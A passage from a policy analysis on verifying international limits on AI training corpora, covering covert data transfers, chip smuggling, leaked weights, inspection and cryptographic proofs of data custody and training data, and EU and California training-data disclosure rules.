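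### The transfers nobody reports

Every case above became public because somebody involved had a reason to disclose it or because reporters investigated. People who worked on the Malaysian project talked to the Journal, and part of the story came from a company registry. Lapsus$ advertised the data it had stolen. Anthropic and the US agencies wanted to stop the copying of American models. None of these accounts mentions a customs officer or a network operator discovering the data in transit.

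The known cases are a biased sample, because a transfer is more likely to come to light if it involves a victim, a seller, a dispute or an unhappy employee. An organization that copies its own corpus between its sites may have none of these. This kind of transfer would matter most under an agreement limiting training, and its absence from the record is weak evidence that it's rare.

The record can't show how many transfers go unnoticed either. A single known case would suggest about a hundred transfers if one in a hundred becomes public, but about two if half do. The Malaysian case hints that few become public, though it involves only one company. The same engineers had carried drives abroad the year before, and that trip became public only when the Journal reported on the later one.

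Other Chinese developers must also be moving data to foreign chips. Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* summarizes a Financial Times report that the two companies train models in Singapore and Malaysia. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* describes a 2026 plan for about 36,000 more chips in Malaysia. Neither article explains how the training data reaches the servers, but the companies may send it over their own networks. Even a very large corpus can be sent quickly. Alibaba reported 36 trillion training tokens for Qwen3-Max, which is at most 144 TB of text and would take only 32 hours to send at 10 Gbit/s.

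The sample is also biased toward awkward transfers, which reporters are more likely to notice. The four engineers flew with suitcases full of hard drives because they had 80 TB to move and, apparently, a slow connection. A company that uploaded a 4 TB text corpus overnight would attract much less attention.

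## Hiding a corpus compared with hiding model weights or chips

Most proposals for verifying limits on AI count chips, and the reasons for that choice also explain why a stored corpus is harder to find. Four properties decide how easily someone could conceal an object that an agreement restricts:

- Physical footprint is the space, mass and power that the object takes up.
- Specialization is how few innocent uses it has. Finding a highly specialized object is informative in itself, while one with many ordinary uses needs further explanation.
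- Copyability is whether someone can make another one without buying or removing anything.
- Dependence on suppliers is how few companies can produce it, and so how few sales records an investigator would have to check.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) use similar properties in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* to argue that governments can regulate AI most effectively through computing power. They rate chips, data and trained models as follows.

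| Property | Chips | Data | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low |
| Excludability (how easily an owner can keep others out) | High | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | High |

A large AI cluster is hard to hide because it has tens of thousands of chips, draws dozens of megawatts, and fills a building that can cover several football fields. The owner can cut off other users, and while one person is using a chip's computing power, nobody else can. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML produces.

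Data scores lower mainly because anyone who has it can copy it. An owner can keep a dataset private, but once it is published, anyone can easily download and reshare it, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues call this the "copy problem," a term from earlier work, and cite the US government's failed attempts in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. The medium rating for quantifiability seems right for a generated corpus. Anyone with the file can count its tokens, but the count is a poor guide to what a model would learn from them, as the difference between selected and random examples in the s1 experiment shows.

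Baker and colleagues compare six resources that AI development uses. They rate chips as relatively large and relatively specialized. They rate datasets as small, and as only "somewhat" specialized because developers also train smaller models on the same kinds of text. Specialization matters to them because inspectors who track a specialized resource look into fewer unrelated activities, and so expose less confidential information.

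Some model-generated corpora are easier to recognize than these general ratings suggest. Stored logits, for example, are much larger than the text and have almost no use except to train a student model. Plain generated text is much harder to recognize because a company might keep it for many reasons.

Generated text also depends less on a few suppliers than model weights do. Sastry and colleagues count only tens of organizations at the frontier of AI development, which explains the high rating for trained models. Anyone can rephrase web pages with an open model of 1.7 billion parameters. But a corpus that captures a frontier model's capabilities has to come from a frontier model, so it could have as few suppliers as the weights do.

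### Three objects side by side

The table compares a trillion-token corpus with the weights of a trillion-parameter model, such as Mistral Large 4 or Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, and with one rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The rack figures are approximate and describe the GB200 generation. Newer racks tend to use more power and cost more.

| | Trillion-token corpus | Weights of a trillion-parameter model | Rack of 72 AI chips |
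|---|---|---|---|
| Data size | 4 TB, or about 0.2 TB compressed | about 1 TB at one byte per parameter | none |
| Mass | 0.7 kg on one hard drive | 0.7 kg on one hard drive | about 1.4 tonnes |
| Power | none in storage | none in storage | about 120 kW in use |
| Price | a few hundred dollars for the drive | a few hundred dollars for the drive | about $3 million |
| Time to copy at 1 Gbit/s | 9 hours, or 27 minutes compressed | 2.2 hours | impossible |
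| Other uses | customer records, research, product testing | serving users | scientific computing, other AI work |
| Possible producers | anyone with an open model and rented chips | tens of developers at the frontier | a few companies |

The corpus and the weights are about the same size, though the comparison depends on how the text is stored. Plain text is four times as large as the weights, and text compressed with a language model is about one fifth their size. Lossless compression shrinks weights much less because the numbers look almost random. Storing the weights at half a byte per parameter instead of one would halve the file, usually with a small loss of quality.

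The main difference is that someone with the weights can run the model immediately on perhaps a few dozen chips, while the holder of a corpus must first train a model, which takes about 700,000 H100-hours at the draft treaty's ceiling. Discovering a corpus late is therefore less serious than discovering stolen weights late, because the holder still has a large and visible step ahead. But part of a corpus is still useful, whereas part of a weights file is not a working model, so a limit on corpora would have to add up tokens across many files.

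Unlike the corpus or the weights, the rack weighs as much as a small car and uses as much electricity as about 100 American homes. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the rack's speed as 162 × 10^15 FLOP per second, equivalent to about 164 H100 chips. This is ten times the size at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require registration. At 40% of its rated speed, the rack would reach 10^24 FLOP in about six months. Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects frontier data centers to be too large to hide but considers chips spread over many small sites much harder to detect.

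Chips can't be copied, so diverting them can leave a gap between the number imported and the number found on site. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes Bloomberg's investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia's inventory of the company's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000, which left investigators with about 50,000 to ask about. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the chips reached China. Copying a corpus leaves no such gap, because the owner still has all the original files.

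### Smuggled chips

Chips are easier to detect than data, but smugglers have still moved them in large numbers. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year.

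The evidence came from reports by six news outlets and from 132 listings that CNAS found on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100 chips, although CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a median estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China through the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median number of physical chips is lower, about 466,000, because many of them were faster than an H100. ChinaTalk's earlier estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents adds little independent support because it started from the CNAS figure for 2024.

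Epoch AI's number combines two estimates. For the first, it added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounted claims that might be false or overstated and scaled the total up for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. The scaling assumes that about a quarter of diversion has been detected, based on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). For the second, it multiplied the number of chip sellers in China by their likely sales, which gave 700,000. Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two estimates, which by itself narrows the range, so the stated uncertainty may be too small.

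Much of the evidence comes from recent prosecutions. *AI Chip Smuggling*, a summary by the London research institute BISI, reports that US authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two colleagues on March 19, 2026. Prosecutors allege that they used forged documents to divert servers worth $2.5 billion to China and dummy equipment to pass audits. Epoch AI notes that, in the indictment, prosecutors explicitly claim only $510 million worth reached China. Within a week, US authorities arrested three more people over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million. According to an opinion piece in CyberScoop, six men were charged in three weeks.

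Taiwanese prosecutors have also charged executives from Nvidia, Supermicro and several local firms in a case involving 130 servers, according to the OECD's *Nvidia and Supermicro Executives Charged in AI Chip Smuggling Scheme to China* (2026), a machine-written summary of press reports. These are allegations, and Epoch AI notes that courts have not yet tested most of those in its database.

If all of the 466,000 chips traveled in eight-chip servers weighing about 130 kg each, the smugglers moved roughly 7,600 tonnes of equipment. Physical size alone does not guarantee detection, but this smuggling took place under weakly funded export controls. CNAS calculates that three reported smuggling cases probably earned their organizers about $140 million, while the US agency responsible had about $55 million a year for enforcement. An agreement with a chip registry and regular inspections could detect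 smuggling considerably better.

More money for enforcement would help less with a corpus, because the checks that expose chip smuggling depend on sellers and deliveries. Nvidia required its own staff to inspect one $120 million order on site. Epoch AI could estimate the size of the resale market because smugglers advertise, and it assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers. Nobody could make a similar estimate for privately held corpora. An auditor who expects to see a server will also notice if it's missing, which would explain the alleged dummy equipment.

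### Leaked weights

The best-known leak of model weights involved LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta released it in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody on the message board 4chan posted a link to a complete copy. At two bytes per parameter, the four models take up about 235 GB. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files remained available.

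A case from January 2024 shows how people can recognize leaked weights. An anonymous user uploaded a model that other users thought resembled one from the French developer Mistral. Anyone with the file could run it and compare its answers with Mistral's own. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked an older model, and said the copy carried a watermark.

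Unlike model weights, a corpus can't be tested by running it. Its owner could recognize copied passages, but an outsider without the original would have nothing to compare them with. Like the known data transfers, these two leaks are a biased sample, because the leakers posted the files themselves.

### What an inspector could find in storage

Inspectors with full access to every storage device at a declared site could list the files, but a large AI data center has a great many of them. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 using a storage system with a capacity of 240 PB. A trillion tokens of plain text would take up 1/60,000 of that.

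A site that serves a popular model would also contain a lot of generated text. Cankaya cites the OpenRouter figure below. The others come from October 2025 announcements, in which OpenAI reported 6 billion tokens per minute through its developer service and Google reported 1.3 quadrillion per month across its products. Volumes have probably grown since. The announced totals include both the text a model reads and the text it writes, so the table assumes that a tenth is output, as on OpenRouter.

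| Service | Tokens processed per day | Output per day, estimated | Output as plain text | Time to write a trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | 2 trillion | 0.2 trillion | 0.8 TB | 5 days |
| OpenAI's developer service | 8.6 trillion | 0.9 trillion | 3.5 TB | 28 hours |
| Google, all products | 43 trillion | 4.3 trillion | 17 TB | 6 hours |

The one-tenth share could be off severalfold for Google, whose products include short search summaries based on long web pages. Even so, a large service generates as much text in a few days as the largest public corpora of generated text contain. If OpenAI's developer service kept 30 days of output, it would hold about 26 trillion tokens, or 100 TB.

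A labelled corpus is the easiest kind of file for an inspector to learn from. Its columns might contain the source page, the prompt, the generating model and a quality score, so an inspector could identify it in minutes and count its tokens. They could also check the labels by running the named model on a sample, since a model should assign unusually high probability to text it wrote. A party that declares its data honestly would present files like this, and whether the corpus was legal would depend only on what the rule allowed.

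An encrypted archive reveals little more than its size, its date and the account that owns it. Good encryption makes the contents look like random bytes, so 4 TB of encrypted text looks the same as 4 TB of encrypted video or medical records. Encryption can't be treated as suspicious either, since Baker and colleagues recommend it for the user data that companies would have to store for verification.

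The parties would therefore need a procedure for unexplained files. Baker and colleagues suggest steps for handling ambiguous findings, starting with a request for clarification. If that fails, the inspectors could open a focused investigation, then ask for more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the chips involved, or partial penalties. Baker and colleagues also note that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate as a violation, as in nuclear inspections. That would let inspectors act without decrypting the file, but it would put pressure on holders with legitimate secrets.

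User logs that a commercial service lawfully keeps are harder to tell apart from a training corpus, because the text can be identical. But raw logs also contain account numbers, timestamps, billing records, abandoned conversations and many near-identical requests. Developers usually remove duplicates and personal details from a training set, discard poor answers and add scores. An inspector who found that a company had processed its logs this way would have only weak evidence of intent, because companies also grade conversations to improve their products or investigate abuse.

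Verification may require companies to keep logs. In one method in the paper by Baker and colleagues, inspectors rerun part of a declared workload to confirm that the chips did what the operator claimed, so they need the original prompts and outputs. In the paper's example, storing text on a solid-state drive for a month adds only about 0.02% to the cost of running a 70-billion-parameter model on it.

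Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect users, including keeping the data for only a few days and keeping only a random sample. Both would also limit how much generated text accumulates. A time limit alone would do little at the largest services, since three days of output from OpenAI's developer service is about 2.6 trillion tokens. A 1% sample kept for 30 days would be only 0.26 trillion tokens. The inspectors would have to choose the sample, because a company that chose its own could keep the most useful text.

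An unaltered copy of a public dataset is easy to recognize by its hash, a short number calculated from a file's contents. Two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology already publishes hashes of common software so that forensic examiners can skip known files, and inspectors could skip published training sets in the same way. A filtered or rearranged copy would have a different hash, so inspectors would have to compare individual documents.

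A treaty could hardly prohibit possessing a public dataset. NVIDIA's second release contains at least five times as much generated text as a model trained at the draft treaty's ceiling might need, so a ban on holding that much would apply to universities and hobbyists who have downloaded it. The corpora worth searching for are therefore those better than the public ones, especially text from a strong model that outsiders can't run, and size doesn't distinguish them from public datasets.

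When generated text is mixed with web text, an inspector can estimate the generated share but learn little about who produced it. Suppose a detector flags a fraction t of generated documents and wrongly flags a fraction p of human ones. If it flags a fraction f of a random sample, the generated share s is:

s = (f − p) / (t − p)

If a detector flags 90% of model-generated documents, 5% of human-written documents and 47.5% of a sample from the corpus, then about 50% of the corpus is model-generated. A sample of 10,000 documents would give this figure to within about one percentage point if the detector's error rates were exactly right. Errors in those rates matter much more. If the detector actually flagged 15% of human-written documents, the model-generated share would be 43%.

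Inspectors could measure p on web pages archived before 2022, which people almost certainly wrote. t is harder to measure because it depends on the model that wrote the text and the prompt it was given. Rephrased pages may also keep much of their original wording, although inspectors could search web archives for the source pages.

Even an accurate estimate of the share of generated text in a corpus would be ambiguous. Recent web crawls already contain many unlabelled generated pages, so someone who only downloaded web pages would have some generated text too. An ordinary developer would also have both kinds of text on disk, since Niklaus and colleagues got their best results by mixing them.

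### Traces that do not depend on size

People who worked on a corpus know about it, however small the file is. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects involve hundreds of employees. Their list of people who might know about hidden chips includes researchers, officials, construction workers, maintenance and security staff, suppliers, and people in finance and procurement. Far fewer of these people would know about a hidden corpus. The engineers who generated and processed it would know, as would the managers who approved the work and perhaps the storage administrators.

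Employees can provide useful information without knowing about any violation. An engineer who ran a large generation job might notice that the declared token count was too low. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send relevant staff to an office that the inspectors secure, so that a visit would not identify anyone as a whistleblower. They are unsure whether this would work against an employer with loyal staff who know only their own part of the work. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private organizations and weakly effective against states. That rating is for training spread over hundreds of sites, which requires many workers, so it is probably too optimistic for a hidden corpus.

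Access logs can show which account read or copied a file, and when. They are most useful when an independent cloud provider keeps them, because a company that runs its own storage also controls its own logs. The logs may record only that someone read a file, which would be normal for any dataset in use.

Purchase records are much better evidence for chips than for data. Rahman argues that financial investigators would notice private purchases of AI hardware costing millions or billions of dollars. But hard drives are cheap, and companies buy them constantly. The compute to generate a trillion tokens might cost between $60,000 and $1.8 million at $2 per chip-hour, depending on the model, and the charge could appear on a cloud provider's invoice. Buying a corpus would leave a contract and a payment, and the seller would also have records of both.

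Generating a corpus also uses chip time that an operator may have to account for. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which a data center adds up its verified chip use and compares the total with what its chips could have done. Over 30 days, 10,000 H100 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. Generating a trillion tokens would take about 12% of that with a 70-billion-parameter model and 0.4% with a model as small as SmolLM2. Even the larger share would show up only if the accounts were precise. Scher and Thiergart give an example in which chips do 50% more work than the operator reports because they repeat some calculations to save memory. The method also covers only text generated after the accounting starts.

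A hidden corpus is probably easiest to detect when someone trains a model on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a security processor that would track the work each chip does. Every intermediate result would carry a record of the computation that produced it, which auditors could trace back to the model's random starting weights. The records could also include hashes of the training data, so that a developer could later prove which data it had used. The simplest way to show that no forbidden text was used would be to require that all the data come from known, audited datasets.

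No such system covers today's chips, and Rahman notes that most existing chips cannot be upgraded to support these hardware controls. The methods Baker and colleagues survey might also miss the training run, because they apply to thousands of chips running for several months. Two thousand chips would provide about 2.9 million chip-hours in two months, around four times what a run at the draft treaty's ceiling would need. The treaty's advance reports of training data would still cover such a run, so an undeclared corpus would show up as a mismatch between the report and the hardware records. Hashes can confirm the mismatch, but an auditor cannot identify the undeclared text from a hash without a copy to compare.

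## Checking who holds which dataset

A custody rule would limit who may hold a corpus, where they may keep it and how many copies they may have. The case for using custody as a verification target rests on four claims:

1. Inspectors can identify the corpus, so that two people looking at the same file would agree on whether the rule covers it.
2. They can locate the copies that a party declares.
3. They can establish that no other copies exist.
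4. Holding the corpus matters in itself, even if nobody has trained a model on it.

Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, 2024) argue that governments could use data to govern advanced AI, beyond regulating harm to consumers and creators. Among other measures, they propose that developers report their datasets and that data vendors check who their customers are. They accept the drawbacks Sastry and colleagues list, such as how easily data can be copied, and add that anyone with a model can covertly produce more. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that rules centered on data will last longer than rules based on measures of model capability, whose trends are hard to predict.

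Most of these proposals apply when someone makes, sells or trains on data, but a custody rule also has to work for files that nobody is using.

### Identifying a corpus

A hash commitment is the simplest way to commit a holder to a particular file. The holder calculates the hash of the whole corpus and gives it to the inspectors. With SHA-256, a common standard, the hash is 32 bytes long. Sharing the hash reveals none of the text, but the holder can no longer swap in a different file, because nobody knows how to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

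Checking a single hash of a trillion-token corpus means reading all 4 TB. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing each document separately, then hashing the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. For a corpus of four documents, A, B, C and D, the holder hashes each one, combines the hashes of A and B into one and those of C and D into another, and combines these two into the root. To prove later that C belongs to the corpus, the holder sends C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The inspector recalculates the root from these and compares it with the one on record. FinePhrase has 1.35 billion documents, so its tree would have 31 levels, and a proof for one document would be 992 bytes plus the document.

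Even a small edit changes the hash, so a holder could evade the rule by rewriting every document. Rewriting a trillion tokens with a model as small as SmolLM2 would cost about $60,000. The rewritten corpus would probably keep much of its value for training, at least if it consisted of rephrased web pages.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest canary tokens, which are unique made-up strings that a data producer plants in its documents. A model that later reproduces one has almost certainly trained on that data. This helps a company whose data was stolen. It does little against a government hiding its own corpus, because the government would have no reason to plant canaries and rewriting the documents could remove any that were there.

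An agreement could avoid the problem by defining the restricted class more broadly, for example as any collection of more than 100 billion tokens written by a model above some level of capability. Inspectors could then recognize a labelled corpus quickly but would struggle with an unlabelled one. Thakur and Hausenloy (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data*, warn that synthetic data could weaken the governance of both data and computing power. Inspectors can therefore identify a corpus that its holder has registered and not altered, but it is doubtful that they can identify any other.

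### Proving that a party has a declared file

In 2007, two groups of cryptographers published ways to prove that someone still has a large file without sending all of it. Ateniese and colleagues called theirs provable data possession, and Juels and Kaliski called theirs a proof of retrievability. Both groups designed their methods for cloud storage, where a customer wants to know that the provider hasn't lost or quietly deleted a file.

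In a simple version, the holder of a 4 TB corpus splits it into about a billion blocks of 4 KB and commits to them with a Merkle tree. The inspector later names some blocks at random, and the holder returns them with the hashes that connect them to the root. If the holder has lost a fraction f of the blocks, the chance that c random requests reveal the loss is:

1 − (1 − f)^c

If 1% of a file's blocks are missing, requesting 460 random blocks has a 99% chance of revealing the loss, whatever the size of the file. Sending those blocks would take about 2.3 MB, but the published schemes shorten the reply by combining them into one answer.

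A small loss could still escape notice. Proofs of retrievability handle this by having the holder first add redundant data, so that anyone with, say, 95% of the blocks can rebuild the rest. Any loss too large to repair is then large enough for the inspector to detect.

A correct reply shows that the holder can access the file, but the file may not be at the declared site. Inspectors could narrow down the file's location by timing the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the round trip to a block stored 1,000 km away takes at least 10 milliseconds. A hard drive needs about that long to find a block, so timing could not distinguish a local hard drive from a faster device 1,000 km away. A strict time limit would still rule out a holder who had deleted the text and was regenerating each requested block with deterministic inference, since that would take seconds.

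Another method, proof of replication, can show that a provider keeps several separate copies of a file. The provider must encode each copy differently by a slow process, so it can't use one copy to answer questions about another. The method was developed for cloud customers, who worry that a provider has too few copies, so it establishes a minimum number. It doesn't establish the maximum that an arms inspector needs.

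Proofs of possession are more useful for rules that require a party to keep a file. Inspectors would need such rules to rerun declared workloads. Developers usually keep training data anyway, so they can train on it again and trace faults, but they have less reason to keep customers' conversations. Cost is no reason to delete those conversations, since Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data costs on the order of 0.01% as much as running inference on it.

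Privacy is a bigger obstacle than cost, since some AI companies let customers choose to have no data kept. Baker and colleagues suggest several remedies besides short storage periods and small samples. Customers could keep their own logs and submit them on request, or a company could store encrypted logs in each customer's own country. Small customers could vouch for their own data, on the theory that a large violation would require an implausible number of them to work together. These remedies make custody harder to track. If customers keep their own logs, a service with thousands of business customers creates thousands of lawful holders of generated text.

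A company could also manipulate which of its records are sampled. Suppose it has to keep every record whose hash falls in a certain range, about one in 256. Baker and colleagues point out that the company could make tiny changes to a record, for instance in the last digits of its logits, until its hash fell inside or outside the range, as the company wished. It could then choose its own sample while appearing to follow the rule. They suggest that the company first send the inspectors hashes of all the records and let them pick blindly, so that the company commits to the records before it learns which ones it must keep.

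### Proving that no other copy exists

A proof of secure erasure is the closest cryptography comes to showing that a file is gone. Perito and Tsudik proposed it in 2010 for small embedded devices. The inspector sends the device as much random data as its memory can hold, then asks for proof that the device has stored all of it. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that passes must have overwritten everything else. The inspector has to know the device's true capacity and cut off its connections during the test, because otherwise the device could keep the old contents in undeclared memory or send them to another machine.

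The same test would work on a hard drive, but slowly. Filling a 36 TB drive takes about 40 hours and reading it back takes about as long, though inspectors could test every drive in a building at the same time. The operator would first have to move its legitimate data to other drives, which the inspectors would then have to check too. Inspectors would then know that the tested drives no longer held the corpus, but not whether somebody had copied it earlier.

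A party with one copy of a corpus has the same information as a party with ten, so both can give identical answers to every question about the file. An inspector who sees only the answers can't tell the two apart, and no improvement in cryptography would change this for ordinary files. Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because uranium can't be duplicated, so they can subtract what left a plant from what entered it and compare the result with what they find.

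There are two partial exceptions. First, an agreement could require that certain text be generated, stored and used only inside sealed hardware. If the hardware were secure, no readable copy would exist outside it. This would not help with text that already exists, and Baker and colleagues say that verification features built into AI chips still face unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges. Second, quantum cryptography allows proofs of deletion, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. These proofs work only for data that the recipient has not yet decoded into ordinary form.

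Without a proof, inspectors would have to rely on people and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues include national intelligence work among their six layers of verification. They note that it is well established and that a state may be able to do it alone. But it is more adversarial than other methods and hard for other countries to check, and nobody knows how often it succeeds.

The best-known example is Iran's nuclear archive. On the night of January 31, 2018, agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, broke into a warehouse in southern Tehran and took records of Iran's past work on nuclear weapons. Three months later, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said the haul weighed half a ton and consisted of about 55,000 pages of paper and another 55,000 files on 183 compact discs. A disc holds about 700 MB, so the digital files took up at most 128 GB, which is less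 than a trillion tokens of text would take up when compressed with a language model.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited Iran's declared nuclear sites during this period, but the warehouse was not one of them. Israeli intelligence found the archive. Iran called the documents fabricated, so other governments had to decide how far to trust Israel's account. The files were still useful to the inspectors, who later found traces of uranium at places identified in the documents.

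The case shows that a determined intelligence service can find a hidden archive, but it's weak evidence that one would find a corpus. The warehouse was full of safes and paper, and Israel reportedly watched it for a long time before the raid. An equally important corpus might be on a single drive in an office. The seizure also didn't establish that Iran had no other copies, since someone could have copied the discs in an afternoon.

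### Whether holding a corpus matters in itself

Analysts disagreed about whether keeping Iran's nuclear archive broke the 2015 nuclear deal, which banned a list of weapons-design activities but did not expressly ban keeping old records. A rule on corpora would raise a similar question about whether storage alone is a violation, since stored text has no effect until someone trains a model on it.

The main argument for restricting possession is that a stockpile saves time. Suppose a developer with 2,000 H100 chips wants to train a model at the draft treaty's ceiling on 600 billion tokens from a 70-billion-parameter generator. Generating the text and training on it would take about 26 days, or 15 days if the developer already had the text. If a very small model could write the text, having it in advance would save only about nine hours. Who holds a corpus therefore matters mainly when the corpus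 is hard to regenerate.

Scher and Thiergart organized their survey of verification methods around three goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that model evaluations are authentic. None of these goals involves checking who holds a dataset. They chose the goals mainly to illustrate the range of available methods, so the omission does not mean they rejected custody checks.

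Their more specific reasons do count against it. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because chips are closer to the activity an agreement would restrict and partly because their supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. A stored corpus is further from that activity than a chip and has far more possible producers. They also chose the limit on training because the size of a run is sometimes a proxy for risk and because existing policy uses it. Nobody has an equally simple measure for the risk of a stored corpus. They do say future agreements may need to focus on inference or post-training, which would make generated text more central to verification.

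An agreement could also restrict what developers train on and leave possession alone. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe a way for a developer to show a verifier which data produced a model. They call it a proof of training data, and it works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every item in the dataset, then hashes the results together with a 32-bit number of its choice. The output is a seed.
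2. The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order in which it will see the data.
3. The developer trains the model and regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment.
4. The verifier recalculates the seed from the data, or from the hashes alone, and confirms that the developer used the right starting weights and order.
5. The verifier runs the checkpoints on a small sample of the data. Models fit text unusually well just after training on it, so each checkpoint should show this effect most strongly for the text that came immediately before it.
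6. The verifier retrains a few short segments, especially any where the weights moved unusually far, and compares the results with the developer's checkpoints.

The seed prevents a developer from inventing a clean dataset afterwards to explain the same weights, because changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different order, which the checkpoints would no longer match. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests add about 1.3% to the computation used in the original run, excluding any retraining of segments. This assumes that the verifier samples 1% of the data and that running a model takes a third as much computation as training it.

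They tested the method on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 language model trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. In one test, they played a developer who secretly added data to one of the 18 segments of the training run. The additions included code equal to 5% of the segment, or roughly 25 million tokens. The memorization test in step 5 showed nothing unusual, because a verifier can't test for text it doesn't know about. But the weights moved suspiciously far in the altered segment, and retraining it exposed the difference.

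Choi and colleagues say their defenses would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments. This is a serious gap, since the s1 experiment improved a model's reasoning with only about five million tokens. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist before training starts. The verifier needs access to the training data, weights and code, and enough suitable hardware to repeat parts of the run. Choi and colleagues describe the tests as heuristics and don't claim to have proved them secure.

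Later work has made parts of the idea more exact, but only for small models. In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh at Stanford repeated training runs bit for bit on three types of NVIDIA chip. Their largest model was GPT-2, with about 117 million parameters. Kaizen, a system from the same year, produces a cryptographic proof of correct training that reveals neither the data nor the weights. Proving each training step took about 15 minutes for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run would take about six months, without accounting for GPT-2 being 12 times larger.

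All these methods tie a declared dataset to a particular model. A developer could pass every test while keeping a trillion undeclared tokens on another drive. But if every large training run required proof of which data it used, the developer could train on those tokens only in a run too small for the rule to cover or on chips that inspectors didn't know about.

### Declarations that the law already requires

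Every proof described above starts from a declaration, and two laws already require developers to declare something about their training data. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content when they place a model on the EU market. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights, so it leaves out most of what a custody inspector would need.

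| What a custody check needs | What the EU template requires |
|---|---|
| Size of the corpus | One of three ranges for all training text combined: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion |
| Amount of generated text | Only whether the provider used any |
| Generating model | Its name if it is on the market, or otherwise a description |
| Text stored but not used for training | Nothing |
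| Location and number of copies | Nothing |

The middle range covers 4 GB to 40 TB of plain text. A developer with five trillion training tokens could switch from using no generated text to using only generated text and stay in that range. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticizes the template for accepting broad ranges instead of precise figures for the size, makeup and origin of datasets.

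The template's synthetic-data section also excludes the use of AI to "clean or enrich data." It's unclear whether this exclusion covers web pages that a model has rewritten to improve their quality, which make up part of Nemotron-CC. A developer that trains on a public synthetic dataset such as FinePhrase must report it with the other public datasets.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a summary of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must give the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points and whether the developer used synthetic data generation. The number can be a range, and the law does not specify whether a data point is a document, a sentence or a token. The law exempts national security systems that only federal entities can use, which include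 some of the systems most relevant to a treaty. It sets no penalty of its own and creates no office to review the summaries, so enforcement would probably depend on California's general law against unfair business practices. Compliance is hard to judge because nobody has to collect the summaries in one place.

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since August 2, 2026. It can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But according to the Commission's notice, the office will not check whether a provider used specific content for training. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish.

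Most large developers were slow to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI in March 2026, although several small open-source teams had published good ones. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin has continued to search for summaries and grade them. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 7, 2026), AIAL gave most of the summaries a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness. Many were hard to find, and some used vague language about synthetic data even though the template has specific fields for it.

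The number of summaries then roughly doubled. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a page that the lab updates, lists 80 summaries and 46 models that seem to need one but lack it. The figure of 46 is probably an undercount, because the list contains no models from Chinese developers. Pleias, the company that made SYNTH, has the highest grades. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while Microsoft's Phi-4 has a D and an F.

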